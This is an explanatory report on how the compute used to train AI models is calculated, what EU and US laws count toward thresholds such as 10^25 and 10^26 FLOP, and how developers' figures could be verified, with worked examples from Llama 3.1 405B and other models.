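# Measuring and Verifying the Compute Used to Train AI Models

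## What is training compute, and why do regulators ask for it?

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Since 2023, several governments have used this total to decide which models need oversight. The threshold is 10^25 operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros) in the European Union and 10^26 in California. Developers calculate the total themselves, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, points out that the field has no agreed standard for doing so. Regulators who rely on these figures therefore have to ask how accurate they are and whether anyone outside the company could confirm them.

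### The arithmetic of training

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input. Training is the search for good values of those parameters. The developer first splits a large amount of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a row of numbers. In the forward pass, the computer multiplies these numbers by parameters, adds up the products and passes the sums to the next layer of the model. It repeats this layer by layer until it produces a probability for every token that might come next. It then calculates the loss, which measures how far this prediction was from the token that actually came next.

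The backward pass goes through the layers in reverse. For every parameter, the computer calculates whether a slightly higher or lower value would have reduced the loss, and by how much. The training program then moves each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the loss and takes the next batch of text.

A toy model with a single parameter, w, shows the cycle. Suppose the model multiplies its input by w, w is 2, and the right answer for an input of 3 is 9. The forward pass gives 2 × 3 = 6, which is 3 too low, so the squared error is 9. The backward pass gives the slope of the squared error with respect to w, which is 2 × (6 − 9) × 3 = −18. The slope is negative, so a larger w would reduce the error. With a step size of 0.01, the program raises w by 0.18, to 2.18, and the next prediction is 6.54. Large models have billions of parameters or more, and developers train them on trillions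 of tokens, but the work is still overwhelmingly multiplication and addition. The total amount of work grows with both the number of parameters and the number of tokens.

Most developers train in phases. They first pre-train the model on a broad dataset, then usually fine-tune it on narrower data. Fine-tuning is often combined with reinforcement learning, in which the program scores the model's outputs and adjusts the parameters to raise the scores. All these phases use operations, and the total varies considerably depending on which ones are counted.

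Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two floating-point numbers, which a chip stores as a string of digits plus an exponent, much like scientific notation. FLOP/s is a rate, the number of these operations per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* likens the total number of operations to the distance a car has travelled, which makes FLOP/s the car's speed. Because the two abbreviations are easy to mix up, Heim (2024), in *(Training) Compute Thresholds*, recommends writing the total as "FLOP", without a plural s.

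An accelerator (a chip built for the arithmetic of AI) that sustained 10^15 FLOP/s would perform about 6 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. Ten thousand of them together would reach 10^25 FLOP in just under twelve days and 10^26 in about 116 days. A cluster running at half the speed would take twice as long to reach the same total. A training compute threshold applies to that total, regardless of how fast the hardware runs.

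### Why lawmakers chose this number

Lawmakers who want to regulate the most powerful models need a way to identify them, preferably before release. The total number of operations used in training is useful for this because it tracks cost and, at least loosely, capability. Heim estimates that a model trained with 10^26 operations costs roughly ten times as much as one trained with 10^25, so a high threshold spares universities and small companies. Researchers have also found scaling laws, which show that a model's loss falls fairly smoothly as developers increase compute, parameters and data together. Practical abilities improve less smoothly. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3, for example, could barely do arithmetic until performance jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP.

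The most important reason may be that a developer can forecast a training run's compute from its plans, whereas a regulator can only run a capability test on a model that already exists. Large runs use tens of thousands of chips, and no company books those without first estimating how much work they will do. The EU's legislators relied on this point in the AI Act. *Recital 112*, an explanatory passage of the Act reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, cites "the upfront allocation of compute resources" as a reason providers can know in advance that they will cross the threshold.

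The link between training compute and capability is the weak part of the case, and it has been getting weaker. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* cites research that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute about every nine months. If that pace held for three years, a training run could match the results of an earlier run that used sixteen times the compute. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, add that models now gain much of their ability in other ways, such as computing for longer when they answer a question or learning from data generated by other models. They still regard training compute as the best proxy available before deployment, but they would use it only to find the ten or twenty most advanced models at a given time. For that purpose, the compute figure needs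 to be accurate mainly for models near the threshold.

### The rules and their wording

The first such threshold came from the United States. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 covered any model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", or more than 10^23 if the model was trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies had to notify the government of ongoing or planned work on such models and share the results of their safety tests. The order also had a separate reporting rule for computing clusters above a certain speed. President Trump revoked the order on taking office in 2025, and it now matters mostly because later American laws have copied its wording.

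The EU's threshold is in force. *Article 51* of the AI Act, published online by the European Commission, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and so counts as a model with systemic risk, when the "cumulative amount of computation used for its training" exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations. The Commission must amend the threshold when technology makes that necessary. Providers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

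The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission "without delay and in any event within two weeks" once its model meets the condition, or once it becomes known that the model will. The two weeks can therefore start before training has finished, or even begun. The provider must include the information needed to show that the condition holds, and may also argue in the notification that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. If the Commission learns of a model that nobody has reported, it can designate the model as one with systemic risk. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, published in July 2025, allow a provider's estimate an error margin of 30%.

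California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. The text archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". The count includes the original training run and any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer. A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training a model on which it intends to use that much compute, so this law too can apply on the basis of a forecast. The heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to frontier developers with annual revenues above $500 million.

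New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now closely follows California's law. On 27 March 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version that substantially overhauled the law she had signed the previous December, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a frontier model in almost the same words as California's law, although it prints the 10^26 threshold as "10º26". The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

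Congress has passed nothing comparable, but 10^26 operations has become something of a default threshold in federal drafts. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a 2025 bill that uses it, and Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds it in the draft Great American AI Act of June 2026. The July text of the FRONTIER Act, in U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), also uses 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) dates that bill to 23 July 2026.

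By 4 December 2026 there were three serious proposals: a revised FRONTIER Act from Representative Lori Trahan, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the regulators and powers that the three would create, and gives no compute threshold for any of them. But the SAFE draft would allow CAISI, the federal government's AI testing centre, to make companies stay within limits on "inputs to the development of frontier models". Compute is an obvious candidate, and a cap on it would place far greater demands on measurement than a reporting threshold does, because a company would have a direct interest in how every operation was counted.

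### Who supplies the figure

All current thresholds rely on the developer's own account. In the EU, the provider calculates the total, decides whether it exceeds the threshold and supplies the evidence. The two American state laws require even less. Under both, a frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model, covering items such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, but it doesn't have to include a compute figure. Filing as a frontier developer implies that a company has passed 10^26 or intends to, and not filing implies the opposite, but the public has no number to examine in either case. New York's regulator could perhaps ask for one, because large frontier developers must also file a disclosure statement and the regulator can add to its required contents.

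Regulators cannot rely on developers to publish compute figures voluntarily. Heim observed in 2024 that researchers used to release these figures with their models but had largely stopped, probably for competitive reasons. Outsiders therefore have to estimate training compute, and in late 2026 they still disagreed about which models had passed 10^26 operations.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues, describes California's approach as trusting companies to disclose evidence and empowering government bodies to verify it. However, the report mainly discusses claims about risks and safety practices. California's legislators have so far only asked for advice on compute. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definition of a frontier model, and must aim for definitions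 "verifiable by parties other than the frontier developer".

### Measurand, error, uncertainty and verification

In measurement science, the measurand is the quantity that someone sets out to determine, defined fully enough to have one value. For a household's March electricity bill, the measurand is the energy in kilowatt-hours that the household used between the start and the end of the month. If the stairwell lights run off the household's circuit and nobody has settled whether the tenant pays for them, the bill has no single correct amount, however good the meter is.

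Suppose the meter shows 310 kWh when the household really used 304. The error is the difference, 6 kWh. In practice, nobody knows the true value, so nobody can state the error exactly. The supplier can instead state an uncertainty, a range of values that could reasonably be the right one, such as 310 ± 8 kWh, based on tests of meters of the same type. Verification means that another party checks the claim. The tenant might read the meter in person or pay a laboratory to test it.

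Developers measure and report their own training compute. The uncertainty in a reported figure can make it unclear whether a model exceeds a regulatory threshold. If a developer reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP with an uncertainty of 20%, the plausible values run from 7.2 × 10^24 to 10.8 × 10^24 FLOP, and some of them are above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A report of 4 × 10^24 FLOP with the same uncertainty would be clearly below the threshold.

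Arguments about compute thresholds tend to mix up three questions: whether training compute is clearly defined, whether it is measured well, and whether someone else can check it. Without a clear definition, two honest engineers can reach different totals for the same model because one of them includes an abandoned early run, and no measurement can settle which is right. Once the definition is fixed, accuracy depends on the quality of the developer's records and the assumptions in its calculation. But a company might know its own total to within one per cent and still have no way to convince a regulator who has never seen its logs or its data centre.

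## How is training compute calculated?

A developer can calculate training compute from the model or from the hardware. The first method counts the operations the model's structure requires for each token and multiplies them by the number of tokens. The second multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, their running time and the share of that speed they achieved (their utilisation). Either calculation takes a few minutes, but the result will be wrong if the operation count leaves out part of the work or the hardware formula uses the wrong measure of utilisation.

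### Counting operations from the model

A model layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million parameters, one for each pairing of an input with an output. For every token, the chip multiplies each parameter by its input and adds the product to a running total for its output. That is two operations per parameter, so the forward pass of a model with P parameters takes about 2P operations per token.

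The backward pass takes twice as many, because the chip has to calculate two sets of slopes at every layer. One set shows how the loss would change with each parameter. The other shows how the loss would change with each number that came into the layer, and the calculation for the layer before depends on it. Each set takes another multiplication and addition per parameter, which makes 4P. Forward and backward together come to 6P per token, and for D training tokens the total is

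C ≈ 6PD

Adjusting each parameter takes a few more operations, but the program does this only once per batch, which for a large model contains millions of tokens.

Chips can carry out a multiplication and an addition as a single instruction. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which explains how the research group fills in its database of AI models, counts the pair as two FLOP because chip makers do so when stating a chip's speed. Counting the pair as one FLOP would halve the total.

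An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives 6PD as an approximation for some large "dense" language models, which use every parameter to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only some of its subnetworks, so P must be the number of active parameters.

### Where 6PD fails

The formula leaves out attention, the step in which a language model compares each token with the others in its context (the text it is working on). This step has no parameters of its own, and its compute grows with the length of the context. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) gives the usual correction, taken from Google's PaLM model: for each token, add 12 × layers × width × context length, where width is how many numbers represent a token inside the model.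 For each unit of width, comparing a token with another takes two operations, and mixing in the other token's information takes two more. The backward pass triples these four operations to 12, as before.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, 126 layers and a width of 16,384. With a context of 8,192 tokens, attention adds about 8% to the 6P operations per token. Attention equals 6P at a context of around 98,000 tokens, and at 131,072 tokens the total is 2.3 times 6P. Smaller models reach that point at shorter contexts. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) counts 57.9 billion operations per token for a model with 8 billion parameters and a context of 8,192 tokens, which is 20% above 6P.

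The Commission's footnote on this point appears to contain a mistake. It treats a model as large enough for 6PD if its parameters clearly outnumber one twelfth of the tokens in the context. But a standard dense model has roughly 12 × layers × width² parameters, so the ratio of attention operations to parameter operations depends on the context length divided by the width. The footnote should therefore compare the context length with the width. Under its current test, a model with a billion parameters would pass even with a context of a billion tokens. *Don't be lazy* (2025) includes a small, very narrow model with 75.5 million parameters that passes this test easily, yet its full count of 1.25 × 10^18 operations is 1.8 times the 6PD estimate.

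6PD also fails when a model uses the same parameter many times on one input. An image classifier applies the same small filter of parameters at every position in the image, so the amount of computation depends on the image's size as well as the number of parameters. *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* (2019) found a range from 149 operations per parameter in a translation model to 1,111 in ResNets, a family of image classifiers.

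Frozen layers cause the opposite error. If the developer keeps part of a model fixed, the chip doesn't need to compute the slopes for that part's parameters, so the part takes at most 4P operations per token. If nothing before it is being trained either, it takes only the 2P operations of the forward pass. These should still be counted. In a video-generation run described in *Innata-0* (2026), the forward pass of one frozen component added 23% to the operations of the part being trained.

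### Starting from the hardware

The hardware-based formula in the Commission's annex is

C = N · L · H · U

N is the number of chips and L is how long they ran, in seconds. H is the peak rate of one chip in FLOP/s, which depends on the number format. If the cluster mixes chip types, H is an average weighted by the number of each type. U is the average utilisation, the fraction of the peak rate that the chips achieved. If the number of chips changes during training, the developer applies the formula to each period and adds the results.

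One of the Commission's examples is an image generator trained for 200,000 GPU-hours on NVIDIA A100 chips. Each chip has a peak of about 3 × 10^14 FLOP/s, and the Commission assumes 50% utilisation. The training compute is therefore 200,000 GPU-hours × 3,600 seconds per hour × 3 × 10^14 FLOP/s × 0.5, or about 10^23 FLOP.

A company can read N and L from its job records and H from a data sheet. U is harder to determine, and engineers use the word "utilisation" for at least three different percentages.

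### MFU, HFU and busy time

Model FLOP utilisation (MFU) counts only the operations that the model's mathematics requires. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) defines it as tokens per second, times the operations required per token, divided by the peak rate. Calculating it requires no measurements inside the chip.

Hardware FLOP utilisation (HFU) counts everything the chips execute, including repeated work. In *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026), Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues at NVIDIA come close to measuring it directly. They multiply the share of clock cycles in which a chip's matrix-multiplication units were working by its clock speed as a fraction of the maximum, both read from counters on the chip. The result includes some wasted computation because chips process matrices in fixed-size tiles and fill the gaps with zeros, which added 2–3% on average for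 large, well-aligned matrices.

The third percentage, and the one most operators see first, is the "GPU utilisation" that the chip's driver (the software that controls it) reports. This is the share of time in which the chip was running anything at all, so a chip that spends most of a second waiting for data from memory still counts as busy for that whole second. During a healthy training run, GPU utilisation can be near 100% while MFU is 40%. Using it in the formula instead of MFU would then give about 2.5 times the correct answer.

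The Commission's guidelines define U as the "average percentage of GPU utilisation", which could mean either the percentage of time the GPU is busy, as reported by the driver, or MFU. The worked examples assume 50%. GPUs are busy for more of a normal training run than that, so the Commission presumably means a percentage of peak speed. The definition would be clearer if it specified this.

The utilization rate (U) must also be measured against the same peak throughput used for H. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports an average of 558 × 10^12 FLOP/s per H100 chip, which is 56% of NVIDIA's stated peak but 70% of the highest rate engineers have achieved in practice. Multiplying NVIDIA's peak by 70% instead of 56% would inflate the compute estimate by a quarter.

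### Recomputed activations

The gap between MFU and HFU comes mostly from recalculating intermediate results to save memory. During the forward pass, each layer produces results, called activations, that the chip needs again in the backward pass. Storing them all can take more memory than the chip has, so developers can discard most of them and have the chip recalculate them during the backward pass. If the chip recalculates all of them, it runs the forward pass twice and executes 8P operations per token, while the model requires only 6P. HFU is then a third higher than MFU.

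Pedersen and colleagues encountered this in a run on 256 chips. The training software reported an MFU of 26%, but the counters showed 34%. When the team included the repeated forward pass, the software's figure rose to 33%. They describe this as correcting the formula, but by the usual definitions 26% was the MFU and 33% was an HFU.

The Commission lists recomputation among the work that providers need not count, so MFU is the appropriate U for a provider that leaves it out. A figure taken from chip counters includes recomputation and must first be reduced to remove it, by up to a quarter if the run recomputed everything.

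### Llama 3.1 405B by both methods

Meta published enough about Llama 3 405B to apply both formulas. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens, so 6PD comes to 3.79 × 10^25 FLOP, compared with Meta's own figure of 3.8 × 10^25.

Erben and colleagues' study for the Joint Research Centre (JRC) cites a more detailed count of 4.06 × 10^25, which makes the simple formula about 6% too low. Attention seems to explain the difference. They put about 5% of the tokens in contexts of 131,000 and the rest in contexts of about 8,000. For those lengths, adding the full attention term gives 4.34 × 10^25, and adding half of it gives 4.06 × 10^25. Taking half is reasonable because each token in a language model attends only to the tokens before it, and efficient software skips the rest. But other people count the term in full. NVIDIA's benchmarking guide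 for this model uses 2.17 × 10^16 operations per sequence of 8,192 tokens, 9% above 6P per token, which fits the full term. Two engineers could therefore get totals that differ by 7% for this model without either making a mistake.

The hardware method starts with the 30.84 million H100 GPU-hours listed on Meta's model card. (The card's larger total, 39.3 million, covers the whole Llama 3.1 family.) The H100's peak is 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s for the 16-bit numbers Meta used, so the chips could have performed at most 1.10 × 10^26 operations in that time. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports an MFU of 38–43% depending on the set-up, which gives an estimate of 4.2–4.7 × 10^25 operations. At 41%, the MFU for 16,384 chips and ordinary context lengths, the estimate is 4.50 × 10^25.

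| Calculation | Result (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| 6PD | 3.79 × 10^25 |
| Detailed count, with attention | 4.06 × 10^25 |
| GPU-hours × peak × 41% MFU | 4.50 × 10^25 |
| The same, with 10% of the time lost | 4.05 × 10^25 |
| GPU-hours × peak × 100% busy time | 1.10 × 10^26 |

Lost time probably explains much of the remaining difference. Meta had 466 interruptions in 54 days and says that useful training took up more than 90% of the elapsed time. The MFU figures describe the cluster while it was running, whereas the GPU-hours may include the stoppages. Removing 10% of the hours lowers the hardware estimate to 4.05 × 10^25. The match with the detailed count is partly luck, since Meta's figure implies that less than 10% of the time was lost, and the GPU-hours may also include some fine-tuning. Recomputation is unlikely to matter much, because Meta trained on 8,192-token sequences without it.

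The last row of the table uses the driver's percentage. If the chips were busy all the time, the formula would put Llama 3.1 405B above California's threshold of 10^26 operations, although the other estimates are all less than half that threshold.

### How well the two methods agree

Erben and colleagues compared the methods on models in Epoch AI's database whose developers had disclosed the necessary details, and found similar totals. They also cite a 2022 comparison by Jaime Sevilla and colleagues, in which the methods differed by at most a factor of two even though some of the inputs were guesses. A twofold difference is acceptable for charting long-run trends, but it is a bigger problem near a legal threshold, where one method could put a model below the threshold at 7 × 10^24 and the other above it at 1.4 × 10^25.

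Close agreement between the two estimates is also weak evidence if the hardware estimate uses the developer's own MFU, because MFU is calculated from the architecture-based count. It is tokens per second times operations per token, divided by the peak. Multiplying it by the number of chips, the time and the peak gives tokens times operations per token, which is the architecture-based estimate again, apart from differences in which hours are included. An auditor can use the comparison as a check only if U comes from another source, such as the counters on the chips.

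Pedersen and colleagues made that comparison for 608 training jobs run on H100 chips in August and September 2025. The average MFU was 25.1% as reported by the software and 25.0% as measured by the counters. For individual jobs, the two figures differed by an average of 6.2 percentage points, about a quarter of a typical value, and they were closer for large jobs than for small ones. The largest differences came from mistakes in the software's count of operations. For one mixture-of-experts job, the software reported an MFU of 54% when the counters showed 26%. It had counted about three times too many operations because it treated the experts as having the model's full width, when they had a quarter of it. An architecture-based estimate that used this count would have been wrong by the same factor.

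Reflection's Beam, a new mixture-of-experts model, has 23.4 billion active parameters and trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), so 6PD gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Pre-training took 6,144 NVIDIA GB300 chips 21.9 days at an average MFU of 18%. With a peak of 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s per chip, that comes to 5.2 × 10^24 FLOP, more than one and a half times as much. Attention could account for most of the difference, because it makes up a larger share of the compute in a model with so few active parameters. If so, 6PD is a poor approximation for Beam even with the correct parameter count.

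Specialists disagree about which method to prefer. Epoch AI counts operations whenever it can, because hardware estimates usually depend on a guess about utilisation. *Please Report Your Compute*, a commentary in a computer science magazine, also says that counting is generally more accurate, but that the hardware method is easier for complicated architectures. It warns that profilers, the programs that count operations during a run, sometimes overcount or undercount. Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware method to regulators because it is simple, works for any training technique, and doesn't require companies to reveal the model's design or the dataset's size. They admit that its main drawback is that chip-hours don't show what the chips were doing. If a rule excludes some kinds of work, as the EU's does, someone still has to separate that work from the rest.

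### Utilisation in recent training runs

An outsider who knows the chip-hours but not the MFU has to guess the MFU. Epoch AI gives 30–50% as typical of large runs, and the JRC study gives 20–60%. Recent figures include 21% for Beam when running steadily, an average of 25% across NVIDIA's 608 jobs, and 56% for *Deep Ignorance*. The Commission's examples assume 50%, which would make the pre-training estimate for Beam nearly three times too high.

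Reinforcement learning makes the guess much harder, because the model has to generate the answers it trains on. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the model changes with every update, so it must keep generating fresh answers. In tests on 32 chips, *RollPacker* (2025) found that generation took about 70% of each training step. *History Rhymes* (2025) puts the share at 84–91%, and *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) puts it at 81–87% in its main reinforcement learning stage. In the CantoneseLLM project, reinforcement learning took 1,697 GPU-hours, compared with 327 for all other training.

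Generation uses a chip's arithmetic capacity inefficiently. To produce each token, the chip has to fetch the active parameters from memory, and it then does only two operations with each. In training, it can apply the fetched parameters to thousands of tokens at once. Generating many answers in parallel helps, but only up to a point. *An Efficient vLLM-Based Inference Pipeline for Unified Audio Understanding and Generation* (2026) raised MFU on an H100 this way from 0.1% to just under 10%. Answers also vary in length, so chips that finish early may have to wait. In *History Rhymes*, the first chip to finish sat idle for about 76% of the generation phase.

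If chips spend 80% of their time generating at an MFU of 10% and 20% training at 40%, the average is 16%. But the real figures vary so much that an average from another project is of little use. Beam's main reinforcement learning run used about 10,500 chips for four weeks, with roughly four to five chips generating for each one training. At the same peak rate as before, the run would have used 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP if average utilisation was 5%, or 1.1 × 10^25 if it was 18%, Beam's average in pre-training. The higher estimate is above the EU's threshold even without counting pre-training.

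Counting operations avoids this guess but requires two token counts instead of one. Generating a token takes about 2P operations, including for tokens in answers that the developer later throws away. Training on a generated token takes another 6P operations, plus those for attention, which can be substantial when the answers are long.

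## Which activities count toward the total?

Before using either formula, a developer has to decide which activities to count. Making a large model involves much more than one long training run. The developer also tests ideas on smaller models, abandons some runs partway through, uses other models to generate training data, and trains models solely to grade answers.

When a definition leaves open which activities to count, measurement scientists call the resulting spread of values definitional uncertainty. Regulators, their advisers and the industry have also published definitions of training compute that differ on purpose.

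### The EU's list

Under Recital 111 of the AI Act, the cumulative total includes all compute that a provider uses before deployment to make the model more capable. The recital's examples are pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. In the annex to its guidelines, the European Commission generalizes this to say that providers should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. Compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters always counts.

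Synthetic data is training data generated by a model. If the data isn't publicly accessible, the provider must count the forward passes used to generate it, including those for samples it discarded. In the Commission's example, a provider that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute for all 100, because it needed all of them to find the best 10.

The Commission then lists work that providers need not count:

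- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible, since nobody may be able to tell it from other public data
- evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), if they only diagnose problems
- exploratory research and failed experiments, which help the model only through what the staff learned
- training a parent model for distillation, in which a new model learns from the parent's outputs
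- training auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers in reinforcement learning
- recomputing activations to save memory.

This list applies to the 10^25 threshold. The Commission also uses a lower figure, 10^23, as a sign that a model is general-purpose. For that test, it counts only compute that directly contributes to parameter updates, so a provider may need two totals for one model. The guidelines don't bind providers, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them and has been able to impose fines since August 2026.

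### Synthetic data

Erben and colleagues proposed a narrower rule in their study for the JRC. They would count a computation only if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates inputs that depend on the model's current state. Generating reusable synthetic data does neither, so they would leave that computation out.

They argue that model-generated data is much like a dataset written by people, because a developer can store it, sell it or train a different model on it. The compute used to generate it is also hard to audit. UltraFeedback, a public collection of graded answers, came from 17 models, many of them closed models whose compute outsiders don't know. They also argue that a company that generates its own data shouldn't end up with a higher total than one that buys the same data.

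The Commission took advice from the JRC's experts but had little room to follow it on this point, because the recital names synthetic data generation. The Commission's rule also arguably tracks capability better, since a developer that spends heavily on generating and filtering text presumably does so because it improves the model. But the same text adds to the total only if it is private, a distinction unrelated to capability. A company that buys private data also has to count operations that somebody else performed, perhaps without any record of them.

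### Distillation

A parent model can take far more compute to train than the model that learns from it. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) call leaving out the parent model's compute the "distillation loophole" in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*. Their example is the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which learned partly from the outputs of the more powerful DeepSeek-R1. The widely quoted $6 million budget for V3 leaves out the compute used to train R1. They would count everything the developer spends on the work leading to the final system, including parent models and discarded branches.

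But one parent model can teach dozens of others. Counting its training compute in full for each of them would put small models that took little additional compute to train in the same class as the parent, even if they had learned only a fraction of what it can do. Erben and colleagues point out that nobody knows how to convert a parent's contribution into a share of its compute.

According to Casper and colleagues, the Commission's consultation draft counted the training of teacher models, which the final guidelines exclude. Readers still disagree about the final text. The legal blog Technology's Legal Edge concludes in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) that a distilled variant carries the compute of the original model when a provider checks whether it is general-purpose. That reading is hard to reconcile with the list of exclusions.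 But the guidelines also mention distillation among the techniques that make it difficult to say where one model ends, and they treat whatever a provider develops downstream of a large pre-training run as the same model.

Running the parent takes compute beyond what was used to train it. If the parent writes private text for the new model, the Commission's rule on synthetic data covers the compute used to generate that text. Erben and colleagues exclude generation compute when the text is reusable, but they count the compute for running the parent when it supplies "soft labels", meaning its probabilities for every possible next token. Their reasoning is less convincing for soft labels, because a frozen parent gives the same probabilities for a given text whichever model learns from them, so the labels look as reusable as the text. Erben and colleagues list distillation among the problems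 they haven't solved.

### The industry's principles and California's sentence

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, recommends in *Measuring Training Compute* that discarded versions and branches be left out, because the final model doesn't explicitly include information from them. Casper and colleagues reply that this lets a developer omit a substantial part of its work. The Commission and the JRC study would also leave out failed experiments, partly because counting them requires I/O-heavy bookkeeping and partly because an experiment may inform several later models or none.

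 Logging every abandoned run would be laborious, and even a complete log wouldn't show which model to charge it to.

The Forum treats components as one model if they were trained together. If a developer combines several separately trained models and then trains the result further, it has one model and should count all the compute. A chatbot and a separate safety filter that were never trained together are two models, each with its own total. The Forum also accepts approximations that together change the total by less than 5%. It doesn't mention synthetic data, but under its definition a parent model that was never trained jointly with its student would be a separate model.

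*California SB 53* (2025) addresses the question in one sentence, which covers the original run and later modifications such as reinforcement learning, but has no provision on synthetic data, parent models or failed experiments. A company could reasonably argue that generating data comes before the "original training run", and a regulator could reasonably answer that the run was impossible without that data. The state's annual review of the definition must aim to keep it simple and verifiable by outsiders, which makes a long list of upstream activities less likely.

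### Reinforcement learning

Post-training compute used to be small enough to ignore. Erben and colleagues estimate that supervised fine-tuning of Llama 3 405B took about 1% as much compute as its pre-training. For DeepSeek-R1, post-training took roughly 20% of the compute budget, which they say they wouldn't have predicted a year earlier. Heim mentions a small robotics model, Swift, whose fine-tuning used about twice as much compute as its pre-training.

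Much of the compute in reinforcement learning goes to generating answers, which doesn't itself change any parameters. Erben and colleagues would count it because the answers come from the model in its current state. Their example is AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself. Searching for each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while training on that move took about 10^11, so counting only the training steps would miss 99.8% of the compute. The recorded games would also have been much less useful for training a different program.

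The Commission's annex doesn't mention reinforcement learning, but its rules lead to a similar result. The answers the model generates are private synthetic data, so generating them counts, even if the developer discards most of them. The Commission excludes the compute used to train the reward model but doesn't address the compute used to run it. A reward model as large as the main model needs about as many operations to read an answer as the main model needed to write it, so this omission could matter to the total. Under the general rule, these operations probably count, since the scores improve the model.

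A value function predicts how well a half-finished answer will score, and a developer can build one as an extra output of the main model that shares most of its parameters. The Commission excludes the training of value functions even where the auxiliary model "coincides with the concerned model". This contradicts the requirement to always count compute that updates the main model's parameters, since training a shared value function updates them too. Erben and colleagues avoid the conflict by counting the training of both models whenever each one's training depends on the other.

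### Merged models and existing weights

Developers sometimes merge models by averaging their parameters. Suppose a company trains a base model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, makes two specialised versions with another 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP each, and averages them. The total is 9 × 10^24 FLOP if the base run counts once and 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP if it counts once for each version. Erben and colleagues recommend counting shared work once. The Commission requires providers to include the compute behind all the combined weights, which presumably also means counting the base run once, since it happened only once.

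The Commission and Erben and colleagues disagree about how to count compute for models assembled from existing ones. If a developer builds a mixture-of-experts model from ten models trained with 10^25 FLOP each, the Commission's rule gives at least 10^26. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest single contribution, 10^25, because combining models may not create new abilities in proportion to their compute. They concede that this method could hide compute and that regulators might have to switch to the sum. They already recommend adding up the compute for separately trained text and image components, and the boundary between the two cases isn't obvious.

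A company may also start from weights that somebody else trained. Under the European Commission's guidelines, it normally becomes the provider of the modified model only if its modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes cases where this happens as exceptional. For an original model of 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, the limit is 8 × 10^24. If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the limit for a model with systemic risk is a third of the legal threshold, about 3.3 × 10^24, so whether a company has to comply can depend on whether it has that information.

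Inherited compute also seems to count toward the 10^25 threshold. A company that adds 5 × 10^24 to an open model of 6 × 10^24 would have a total of 1.1 × 10^25, although it did less than half of the computation itself. Casper and colleagues would exclude the open model's compute, because its records are often poor and anyone can start from it for free. They would still count it if the same developer had released the open model shortly before.

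In California, lightly fine-tuning another company's frontier model doesn't make a company a frontier developer, because it must perform the 10^26 operations itself. An earlier state bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, set a separate threshold for fine-tuning a covered model. According to a California State Assembly analysis, that threshold was 3 × 10^25 operations, which is 30% of 10^26 and close to the EU's one-third.

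### Models that keep changing

The Commission considers a model's life to begin with its large pre-training run and to include everything the provider later does to it, even after release. Providers below the 10^25 FLOP threshold must keep monitoring their total. A model released at 8 × 10^24 FLOP that receives monthly updates of 3 × 10^23 FLOP would cross the threshold in the seventh month. The Commission's reading is broader than the recital, which refers to work "prior to deployment".

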